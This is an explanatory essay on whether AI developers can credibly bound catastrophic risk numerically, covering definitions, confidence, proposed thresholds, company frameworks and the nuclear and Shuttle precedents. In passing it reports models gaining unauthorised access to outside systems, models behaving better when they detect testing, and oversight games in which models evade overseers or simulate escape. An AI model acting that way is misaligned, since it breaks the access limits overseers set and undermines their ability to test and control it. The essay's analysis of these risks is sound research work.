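# Can AI developers credibly state numerical bounds on catastrophic risk?

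## What a numerical bound on catastrophic risk says

A numerical bound on a risk is a claim that the probability of some harmful event is no higher than a stated figure. Older industries routinely work to such figures, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists several. US aviation rules require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year. Some researchers want frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, to work to similar figures for catastrophes such as mass death or the permanent loss of human control over AI.

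Suppose a developer announces that the chance of its model contributing to a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 a year. Nobody could yet say whether that is true, because the developer has to settle a good deal first, starting with what counts as a catastrophe.

### What the developer has to fix

The meaning of a bound on catastrophic risk depends on what counts as a catastrophe, and definitions vary widely. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). The developer xAI starts at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). OpenAI's "severe harm" means thousands of people dead or injured,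 or hundreds of billions of dollars lost, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no number and reserves "catastrophic risk" for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A cyberattack that seriously injures sixty people could be a catastrophe under the California law but falls far short of one under Anthropic's policy. A developer might therefore honestly put the same model's risk at 1 in 100 under one definition and 1 in 100,000 under another.

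A numerical bound also needs a rule for when a model counts as "contributing" to harm. Koessler and colleagues start with the legal test of whether the harm would have happened but for the model, then point out that this includes a huge number of cases where the model mattered only slightly. SB 53 is narrower because it excludes risks from publicly accessible information, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

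Risk estimates also differ in whose risk they cover. Anthropic's 2026 sabotage report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 covers only that model, and only harm that comes largely from the model's own actions. It excludes cases where people intend the harm, and rates the remaining risk "very low but not negligible". The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead covers the AI agents in use inside four companies over a single month. Both scopes are reasonable, but they are too different for a reader to compare the two results, let alone add them up.

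The unit of time affects both the size of a bound and which harms it covers. One failure in a billion flight-hours is the same rate as one in 114,155 aircraft-years, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), so switching from hours to years makes the figure 8,760 times larger with no change in safety. For AI, Koessler and colleagues think twelve months might suit the business cycle, but note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop and would then fall outside the window. A yearly bound should therefore specify whether the year refers to when the model helps or when people die.

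A figure also depends on certain safeguards. Risk managers distinguish inherent risk, the level before any protective measures, from residual risk, the level after them. A residual figure holds only while the protections work. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter for dangerous content), and its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk worsened retroactively, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The form of release also matters, because a company can monitor users who reach a model through its servers but can do very little once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model run. Anyone can then copy the model and strip out the safety training.

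Finally, the developer has to choose between total and marginal risk. Total risk is the whole probability of the catastrophe. Marginal risk is the part that the model adds:

marginal risk = (probability with the model) − (probability without it)

For a danger that existed before AI, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, Koessler and colleagues generally prefer the marginal figure, stated in absolute terms and not as a percentage increase. But that figure depends on what counts as the world without the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline moves up with every release, total risk can climb without anyone reporting it. For example, if fifty releases in a row each added just under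 1 in 10,000 a year to the risk left by the one before, each announcement could accurately report that small increase while the total annual risk rose by almost half a percentage point.

### Frequency, credence and confidence

Once those blanks are filled, the number could still be either a frequency or a credence. A frequency is a share of observed cases, such as crashes divided by flights. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. There is no set of AI catastrophes to count, so the imagined developer is stating a credence, even if the decimal places make it look like a measurement. That isn't a flaw in itself, but a credence can have good or poor grounds, and an outsider should ask what they are.

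An upper bound also differs from a best estimate, which is the single value a team thinks most reasonable. An upper bound is a value the team thinks the probability does not exceed, and it comes with a level of confidence that the bound holds. A team might, without contradiction, put its best estimate at 1 in 100,000 a year while being 95 percent confident that the probability is below 1 in 10,000 and 99 percent confident that it is below 1 in 1,000. A bound stated without its confidence level is nearly worthless, since anyone can get a smaller number by settling for less confidence.

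A team can be 95 percent confident in a bound on a probability because it is unsure about the state of the world, such as how often attackers get past the filters or whether the model has dangerous tendencies that no test brought out. Each possible state implies a different chance of catastrophe. The confidence is the share of the team's belief that lies on states where that chance stays under the bound. The remaining 5 percent can add more to the team's overall credence in a catastrophe than the other 95 percent does. If the chance in those remaining states is 1 in 100, they alone contribute 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000, which is five times a bound of 1 in 10,000.

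A risk estimate and a developer's confidence in it can change independently. In August 2026 Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated AI research at "low" but was less sure of it than before. According to a news story on Webull, an investing platform, this was because Anthropic's most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that they no longer registered gains in the models' abilities.

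Nobody can check the bound directly. If the risk were exactly 1 in 10,000 per model per year, fifty models would have to run for two hundred years before the expected number of catastrophes reached one, and developers replace their models far sooner than that. The evidence for the bound therefore has to be indirect. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) sorts the available evidence into experiments (mostly tests of models), historical records of incidents, and expert judgement. Tests are better at showing that a capability exists than at showing how likely it is to be used. Incidents are reported selectively, and the records seldom show how much the AI contributed. Experts struggle without data to calibrate on, so their judgement relies on the other two sources and is not fully independent evidence.

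Nuclear engineers also have to reason about accidents that almost never happen. According to Jackson and colleagues, their advantage is that they can specify and bound the ways a plant may fail. Nobody can yet do that for a general-purpose AI system working in open-ended environments.

### The routes developers assess

Developers usually divide catastrophic risk by the route through which a catastrophe could happen. Anthropic's policy names three broad routes. The most familiar is chemical and biological weapons, where a model might help people with basic technical training make a known weapon, or stand in for the scarce specialists needed to design a new one. Another is misalignment, where a model pursues aims or uses methods that its developers did not intend and would reject. A widely trusted system could then carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe. The last is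 automated AI research, where models that do the work of research teams could speed up progress so much that all the other dangers arrive quickly.

The data behind these routes are very uneven. Cybercrime, which several other developers track, is a useful comparison because it is so common. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) could draw on 859,532 complaints to the FBI in 2024 alone. Even so, the estimate they use for the world's annual cybercrime losses ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which is too wide to detect a marginal effect of a few billion dollars. They put the base rate of successful sophisticated attacks with biological weapons at effectively zero in the modern era. An analyst has to ask how a hypothetical novice would have fared without AI, and Anterola and colleagues judged the evidence too limited to support a quantitative limit.

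Misalignment has no historical record of catastrophe either, though there are records of less serious misbehaviour. Anthropic (2026), for example, examined four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. For automated research, Anterola and colleagues track the pace of AI progress, which people can measure, but they would still need an argument to get from a doubling of that pace to a probability of harm.

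A developer that bounds the risk from each of the three routes at 1 in 10,000 has bounded their combined risk at 3 in 10,000, but that total excludes the risk from any other route.

### Five hundred model-years

A small figure for one model can be a large one for an industry. Take ten developers with five models each, running for ten years. That makes 500 model-years. If each model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

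1 − (1 − 0.0001)^500 ≈ 0.049

or about 4.9 percent. To hold the ten-year total to 1 in 10,000, each model would need a figure of about 1 in 5 million a year.

The 4.9 percent figure assumes for convenience that the models fail independently, and Jackson and colleagues warn that risk modellers rarely justify this assumption. Here it can't understate the risk by much, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 5 percent, however the failures are linked. If all fifty models could only fail together, in the same years, the ten-year total would drop to about 0.1 percent. A shared mistake in the input is a more serious worry. Developers use similar methods to train and test their models, so if the reasoning behind "1 in 10,000" is wrong for one model, it may well be wrong for all fifty, which would make the 4.9 percent wrong too.

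### Four tests of credibility

A bound deserves belief to the extent that it passes four tests:

1. The developer has defined the outcome.
2. The evidence would have looked different had the bound been false.
3. The figure allows for the chance that the argument is wrong.
4. Outsiders can check it.

A developer has to define "catastrophe" before any incident occurs. Otherwise, it can decide afterwards that the incident was not severe enough to count.

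The most easily missed requirement is that the evidence must distinguish models within the bound from models outside it. Suppose an observer thinks a bound is 50 percent likely to hold, and the model then passes a safety test. If a model within the bound would pass 95 percent of the time and a model outside it 90 percent of the time, the pass should raise the observer's confidence only to about 51 percent. If a model outside the bound would pass only 5 percent of the time, the same pass should raise that confidence to 95 percent. If a model can tell when it is being tested and behaves better then, passing is weaker evidence that the bound holds.

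An incomplete search can miss incidents. When Anthropic looked for break-ins by its models, it scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. The lack of reported incidents from that set was not evidence of good behaviour, because nobody had checked it.

The smaller the stated bound, the more important it is to account for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. If an argument supports a bound of 1 in 10,000 but has a 1 percent chance of containing a serious error, the chance of error is a hundred times larger than the bound. How much risk this adds depends on how likely catastrophe is if the argument fails.

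Outside checking matters because the developer has a stake in the answer. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on risk give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, and that the process is subjective enough to let them. Hiring an assessor doesn't solve this problem if the company chooses and pays the assessor and can block publication, arrangements that Ziosi and colleagues describe in early audits. A real check must be able to contradict the company, and some do. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that claim. The review relied partly on material Anthropic had not published, so someone with only the public version could not have fully repeated it.

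## The limits proposed for AI and what companies commit to instead

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm that a developer or regulator will accept. Without one, a developer could prove that its model carries less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and a critic could still object that this is far too high. Several researchers have called for risk thresholds in AI, but few have named a figure.

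### The proposals

The most specific figures come from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) reports his argument that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, then an acceptable chance of human extinction must lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Russell concludes that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

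That last step is hard to follow. Working backwards from either end of the range gives a present risk of 1 in 1,000, but the company chiefs whose estimates appear in the same interview put the chance of disaster at 10 to 25 percent, which would make AI at least 10 million times too dangerous. Spreading a 10 percent risk over a century would reconcile the two, since it gives roughly 1 in 1,000 a year, but the interview contains no such step.

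In *Germansplaining*, a newspaper column about a talk Russell gave in Munich, Koch puts the accepted risk of a nuclear meltdown at one in a million a year, ten times higher than in the interview. The limit for extinction is still one in 100 million, which Koch compares to the risk from an asteroid. If both reports are accurate, Russell is using nuclear power to show that the extinction limit should be very small, not to calculate it, and the exact figure is a judgement.

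Russell would also require developers to show before release that the risk of losing control is below the limit. Governments would set the limits, and he told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that they should set a separate limit for each type of consequence.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, asks companies to estimate the risk but doesn't propose a limit. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), which he co-wrote, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. It is named after Arthur Compton, the physicist who reportedly backed the first nuclear test after estimating the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. Tegmark told the Guardian, in *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, that companies building superintelligence must calculate this number. PC Gamer reports that he added that it isn't enough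 to say "we feel good about it", and puts his own estimate at 90 percent. He hopes that if several companies calculated the number by an agreed method, the results would create political pressure for safety measures.

Engels and colleagues made a first attempt at the method. They had language models play four games in which one model tries to evade oversight and another tries to stop it, then worked out how each side's skill grew with general ability. They used those results to estimate how often a chain of overseers would succeed, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one. They set the gap between the first overseer and the final model at 400 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. The estimated success rate was 51.7 percent in a debate game, where a judge guessing at random would score 50 percent, and 9.4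 percent in a simulated escape from an AI company.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that these games are much simpler than real oversight, and the results can't support a bound on anything outside the games. But the implied chance of failure ranges from 48 to 91 percent across the four games, which shows how much a Compton constant could depend on the choice of test.

The Compton constant covers one round of oversight. If rounds recur at a fixed interval τ, each with the same chance p of a permanent loss of control, the time until that loss is as likely as not is

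half-life = τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − p)

If p, the chance of losing control in each round, is 1 in 10,000 and there is one round a year, the half-life of human control is about 6,900 years. With one round a month, it falls to about 580 years. With one round a year and p at 10 percent, it is under seven years. The half-life depends on both p and the frequency of rounds, so a company would need to report both.

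SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management, wants every developer to publish its own quantitative risk tolerance. Its post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* proposes that the developer then work out scenarios in which its model causes harm, estimate the probability and severity of each, and pair every dangerous level of capability with safeguards strong enough to keep the total risk under the stated tolerance. SaferAI does not say what the tolerance should be.

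Koessler and colleagues don't propose a specific limit either. They offer a framework for choosing one and think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set it. Their paper mentions a company that accepts a 0.01 percent increase in the risk of someone acquiring a biological weapon, the same 1 in 10,000 as in the imagined announcement, but only as an example of the choices companies already make. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, also uses percentages for illustration. Its example treats a 1 percent chance of serious harm as acceptable but not a 5 percent chance.

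| Proposal | Outcome | Limit | Period | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, in Whitworth | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | A year, by comparison with meltdowns | Must be stricter than 1 in 10 million for a meltdown |
| Russell, in Koch | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million | A year, by the same comparison | Similar to the risk from an asteroid |
| Tegmark, in Engels and colleagues | Loss of control over superintelligent AI | None; companies should estimate the risk | One round of oversight | Policy depends on the size of the risk |
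| SaferAI, in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* | Severe harm, scenario by scenario | None; each company states its own | Left open | Companies already accept some level of risk without stating it |
| Koessler and colleagues | Deaths, economic damage and similar harms | None; ideally regulators decide | Twelve months might suit | Weigh harms, benefits, the cost of safeguards and uncertainty |
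| Caputo and colleagues | Harm of graded severity | Illustrative percentages only | Left open | Tiers should reflect what society will tolerate |

Only Russell's proposal contains a number that a developer could pass or fail.

### How to derive a limit

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators mainly decide what level of risk is acceptable by copying other industries, weighing costs against benefits, or looking at what risks people already tolerate.

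Most regulators copy existing limits, so many of them use the same limit for the risk to any one person, a one-in-a-million chance of death a year. They agree far less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. Suppose an AI system had a 1 in 100 million chance per year of causing such an accident. That risk would be a hundredth of the highest acceptable level under the British criteria for transporting dangerous substances, but ten times the level that counts as unacceptable under the Swiss criteria for fixed installations and tunnels.

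The choice of figure matters even within a single industry. Engels and colleagues cite a US limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor core, which is what people usually mean by a meltdown. Russell makes his extinction limit 10 to 100 times stricter than his meltdown figure of 1 in 10 million. Applying the same factor to the US limit would give 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million, a thousand times more permissive than his limit. For aviation, Engels and colleagues use a fatality rate of 1 in 100,000 flight-hours, while Koessler and colleagues use the 1-in-a-billion limit on failures that prevent safe flight. These measure different things, so "the aviation standard" for AI could mean either one.

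No other industry has a limit on the risk of killing everyone. One way to extend existing rules is to keep the expected number of deaths constant, so that an accident a thousand times deadlier has to be a thousand times rarer. Extinction would kill about eight million times as many people as an accident with 1,000 deaths, so dividing the range above by eight million gives a limit between 1 in 8 trillion and 1 in 800 quadrillion a year. Another way is to apply the common limit on individual risk. Since extinction kills everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens, so the limit is one in a million a year. The two approaches give limits that differ by a factor of at least eight million, and Russell's figures lie between them.

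Cost-benefit analysis is rarer, though Koessler and colleagues name shipping as the notable exception. Maritime regulators calculated how much benefit, measured by company revenue, aviation requires for each expected death, then applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because much of the benefit might be scientific advances that aren't reflected in any company's revenue.

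The method can also give almost any answer, depending on its inputs. If advanced AI saved a million lives a year and only deaths counted, the lives saved would balance an annual extinction risk of 1 in 8,000 in a world of eight billion people. That limit is looser than the 1 in 10,000 that the imagined developer announced. But extinction would also prevent future people from being born. If they count equally and outnumber the living by a thousand to one, the limit tightens to about 1 in 8 million. Both the million lives saved and the thousand future people per living person are assumptions that the analyst has to choose.

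Some regulators have based risk limits on the risks people already accept, either in everyday activities like driving or in industries with similar benefits, such as coal in the case of nuclear power. But drivers choose to drive and get the benefit themselves, while most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have made no comparable choice. Caputo and colleagues suggest surveying the people affected, which would at least show what they think of the AI risk itself.

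Experts have no clear favourite among these methods. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 specialists in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Support averaged about 0.6 each for relying on expert opinion, on other industries' limits and on cost-benefit analysis, and −0.02 for relying on the risks people accept in daily life. The specialists also tended to agree (0.82) that other industries' thresholds may not apply to AI, so their support for borrowing those thresholds was weak at best.

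### Arguments for and against risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues' main argument for risk thresholds is that they concern the harm itself. A limit on a model's size or abilities may restrict something harmless and miss something dangerous. Risk also provides a common unit. If a company estimates expected deaths from both cyberattacks and biological weapons, it can see where a given amount of safety work would save the most lives. Without that unit, it may unknowingly tolerate far more danger in one area than in another. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could get this benefit from risk estimates alone, without a threshold.

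A threshold commits a company in advance to a limit on risk. Without one, a company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. A threshold also lets the company choose its own safeguards, so regulators don't have to write into law today's methods, which will become outdated.

The main argument Koessler and colleagues give against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. There are few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might want to misuse them. Another objection is that a general-purpose system has so many uses that no developer could foresee all their consequences, or fairly take responsibility for them. They answer that a regulator can restrict the threshold to certain effects,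 such as large-scale harm from a single event.

Committing to a limit in advance stops a company from arguing later about what is acceptable, but the company still has a motive to produce a low estimate, as Koessler and colleagues warn. One of their remedies is to split the estimate among separate assessors. For a biological attack, one would estimate how much the model helps with the idea, another how much it helps with acquiring the material, and others would take the remaining steps through to release. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to bias the total.

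The anonymous forum post *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* rejects the exercise on these grounds, though it is mostly a long list of limits from other industries. Its author believes those industries keep people safe through abundant caution, and fears "regulation asking for fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments".

Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise based on capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do that stand in for limits on the risk it poses. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then use a risk model, a breakdown of the path from the AI system to the harm, to find the capabilities at which risk would exceed that level and the safeguards that would bring it back down. It would base day-to-day decisions mostly on the capabilities, which it can test.

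They want the risk threshold to inform these decisions without settling them. Exceeding it might require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, but wouldn't automatically block a release. They also describe the two-level system common in other industries. Above the upper limit, risk is unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it. Between the two limits, a company must keep reducing risk until further safeguards would cost grossly more than they are worth.

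Under this compromise, a company still needs unreliable risk estimates to find the capability at which risk reaches 1 in 10,000. These are the same estimates it would need to apply the limit directly, but it needs them earlier and less often. Koessler and colleagues also allow a company to keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too loose, if the benefits are large or there is good reason to distrust the estimates. That is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it gives the company back much of the discretion that the threshold was supposed to remove.

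The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues mostly supported using risk thresholds to inform decisions. On average, they gave 1.22 to using the thresholds to inform releases and 0.56 to using them to set capability thresholds. A strict rule against releasing any system over the limit averaged 0.00, and the worry that companies would play down risks to stay under a limit averaged 1.44. Support for basing capability thresholds on risk was weakest in the private sector, where it would matter most. Respondents there averaged −0.08, against 0.70 for everyone else. The survey is not fully independent support for Koessler and colleagues, since Schuett co-wrote both papers. Schuett and colleagues also admit that their questions may have implied that thresholds are a good thing.

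### Whether a capability threshold avoids the problem

Companies have mostly adopted the capability thresholds and left out the risk thresholds that were meant to guide them. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies founded, explains the industry's reasons in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It accepts that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm. But it argues that aviation regulators can set a maximum rate of catastrophic failure because they have data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers, it says, have little historical data, their systems may fail in new ways, and the results depend on complicated interactions between the technology and society. The forum adds that choosing a limit would require many parties to agree on hard questions of value.

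The Frontier Model Forum therefore regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise. They track danger better than limits on training compute do, and companies can measure capabilities more easily than risk. The Forum also sees promise in an approach from Meta, in which the company lists intolerable outcomes and then assesses whether a model could "uniquely enable" a scenario that leads to one. The baseline problem arises here, because a model is less likely to count as a unique cause once competitors have released others that can do the same.

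SaferAI argues that a company that sets a capability threshold has already chosen a level of risk, whether or not it realises this. Its post describes a conversation its staff often had about Anthropic's safety levels, which match dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. One person objects that the safeguards are too weak because a certain scenario could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that scenario at about 5 percent and considers this acceptable, because it would be hard to get much lower and holding back could be just as risky. They now disagree about whether to accept at least 50,000 expected deaths, which a better test of the model's capabilities wouldn't resolve.

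A limit on a model's capabilities can allow very different levels of annual risk. Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards once its model raises a terrorist group's chance of building a working biological weapon by one percentage point. A model just below that threshold meets the company's standard. If two groups a year make a serious attempt with the model's help, the model adds almost 2 in 100 to the annual risk that such a weapon is built. If one group tries every hundred years, it adds almost 1 in 10,000. The company can measure the percentage-point increase, at least roughly, but the threshold doesn't account for the number of groups that try, which makes a 200-fold difference in this example.

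SaferAI is right that the judgement is unavoidable, but it may be one that nobody can make well. A company that wrote down "two attempts a year" might be wrong by a factor of 200, and its final figure would be wrong by the same factor. The reason to write it down is that outsiders could then see and challenge the assumption. SaferAI points to nuclear power, where early risk estimates were poor but led experts to publish their methods and improve them.

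Explicit risk estimates wouldn't always lead to stricter rules. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. If few people want to misuse a capability, or society has good defences against it, a threshold based only on whether harm is possible may be too strict.

### What company frameworks contain

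Most leading developers now publish a safety framework, a policy that describes which dangers they look for and what they will do about them. Some earlier commitments included vague risk limits. In 2018 Google promised to go ahead with potentially harmful AI applications only where it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues classify this as a risk threshold, but a very vague one. Anthropic wrote in its evaluation of Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, that its policy aimed to keep risks to society "below acceptable levels". SaferAI quotes that sentence as a typical example of this vagueness, since Anthropic didn't say what level was acceptable.

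The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, in which SaferAI researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance, which the researchers take to mean a maximum risk expressed in probability and severity. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. The low scores suggest that no framework stated a clear maximum probability for a defined harm.

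The scores reflect SaferAI's own view of good practice. The criteria come from a risk management framework that SaferAI helped develop, which calls for the kind of explicit tolerance that the Frontier Model Forum considers premature. A company that agreed with the forum would lose marks for deliberately not setting one. The scores also measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. SaferAI suspects that some developers make numerical estimates but keep them private because the numbers would look unserious.

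One result is less open to that objection. The researchers calculated that a company adopting the best practices found among the twelve would score 75 percent on governance, which covers matters such as audits and board oversight, but only 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risk. Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but they had much less good risk analysis to copy. The researchers suggest that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. The forum gives a similar explanation.

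The frameworks also leave companies a lot of discretion. Most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and several measure a company's risk relative to that of its competitors. Some companies have weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

The 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines catastrophic risk without numbers, and the company also rated its own models in words that year. One reader could take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million, and both could accept it as accurate.

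### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category that includes by default any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. According to Koessler and colleagues, the Act calls for measures against these risks to be proportionate and to take account of their severity and probability. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, under which they send the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria for risk management. Caputo and colleagues note that the code's third draft, from March 2025, explicitly asked companies to sort risks into tiers. They wrote that June that companies still decided how much risk was too much, which they considered a political question.

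California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though the SaferAI evaluation found it unclear what would count as a violation. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to avoid numbers, because a promise to keep risk "acceptable" is difficult to break, while a company that promises to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year could be fined if its own analysts estimated 1 in 5,000.

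## How very small risk figures have held up in other fields

Most proposals for limits on AI risk borrow from nuclear power and aviation, assuming that those industries know how likely their disasters are. Reactors have now run long enough to test that assumption for nuclear power, by comparing how many meltdowns engineers predicted with how many happened.

### Nuclear power

The early figures for reactor accidents were little more than guesses. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the chance of a catastrophic accident at around 1 in a million per reactor-year. It admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact value, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In the mid-1960s a contractor estimated the chance at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion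 a year. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel 2016), an official history, recounts that the Commission didn't believe this estimate and blamed common-cause failures, in which one mistake disables several safeguards at once. If the same mechanic services two pumps incorrectly, they may well fail together, and multiplying their separate failure rates gives far too low a chance that both fail.

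The method that regulators use today dates from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, spent 70 person-years on the study. They drew event trees, which start from a fault such as a burst cooling pipe and branch each time a safety system either works or fails. For each safety system they also drew a fault tree, which traces the system's failure back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. Engineers had failure records for pumps and valves, so the team could calculate the chance of a system failure that nobody had ever seen. They then added up the probabilities of all the branches that ended in a melted core and got 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

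American reactors of this kind had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without a meltdown, so the estimate extrapolated a hundredfold beyond experience. Rasmussen's team extrapolated much further for deaths, putting the chance of an accident that kills 1,000 or more people at 1 in 100 million per plant-year. The team estimated that its accident probabilities were uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction. It admitted that it couldn't prove it had thought of every accident, but considered it unlikely that it had missed an important one.

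After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven specialists under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method as the best available but concluded that the error ranges were "greatly understated". They couldn't say by how much, or even whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. Poor treatment of common-cause failures had probably lowered the figure, but Rasmussen's team had also raised it by giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident. The group also found the calculations so hard to follow that outsiders had struggled to check them.

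Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which defended the study, argued that Rasmussen's average figure was probably 12 times too high, but accepted that the study's error ranges were too narrow by a factor of 13.

In January 1979 the NRC (1979) said it did not consider the study's overall risk estimate reliable. It told staff to keep using the method, mainly to compare designs or accidents. They were also to warn readers against placing much confidence in estimates "well below the values set by experience". Ten weeks later, a reactor's core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

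Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four core melts in power reactors up to the end of 2011: Dumfries in Britain in 1967, then Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Reactors worldwide had by then run for 14,766 reactor-years, which gives one core melt per 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548. Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 lies outside that interval. At his rate, the expected number of melts would have been 0.74, and the chance of four or more about 0.7 percent.

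This comparison is a little unfair to Rasmussen, whose team studied American water-cooled reactors, not Soviet ones. American reactors had one core melt in 3,731 reactor-years. At his rate of 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one melt over that period would be about 17 percent, so the American record alone doesn't refute his estimate. NRC commissioner George Apostolakis similarly criticized worldwide comparisons after Fukushima as oversimplified, according to Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*. The worldwide count also involves judgement. Rose and Sweeting treat the three melted reactors at Fukushima as one accident because one tsunami caused them all. Counting them separately gives a rate of about 1 in 2,500 reactor-years.

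By 2012, the world's nuclear reactors had had three to five core damage accidents, according to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012). That is three to five times the number expected at the usual limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which implies about one. There had also been two to four large releases of radioactivity, a rarer and worse outcome. The equivalent limit for these is 1 in 100,000, which implies about 0.1 releases, so the actual number was 20 to 40 times the expected one.

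Some analysts responded by widening their estimates. In its 1990 follow-up to Rasmussen's work, the NRC presented core damage frequency as a probability distribution, on the grounds that nobody can calculate it with certainty. The average values in that study and a German one ran from 4 in a million to 3.4 in 10,000, depending on the reactor, and the rate that Rose and Sweeting observed falls just inside that range. India's nuclear operator, by contrast, has quoted 1 in 10 million per reactor-year for Kudankulam. At that rate, the world's entire fleet would average less than one core melt every 20,000 years.

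### The Space Shuttle

NASA managers' risk estimates held up far worse than Rasmussen's. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the breakup of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In an appendix to its report, he found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

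The shuttle programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights. It had lost two shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights was about 39 percent by the engineers' estimate and about 1 in 1.1 million by the managers'.

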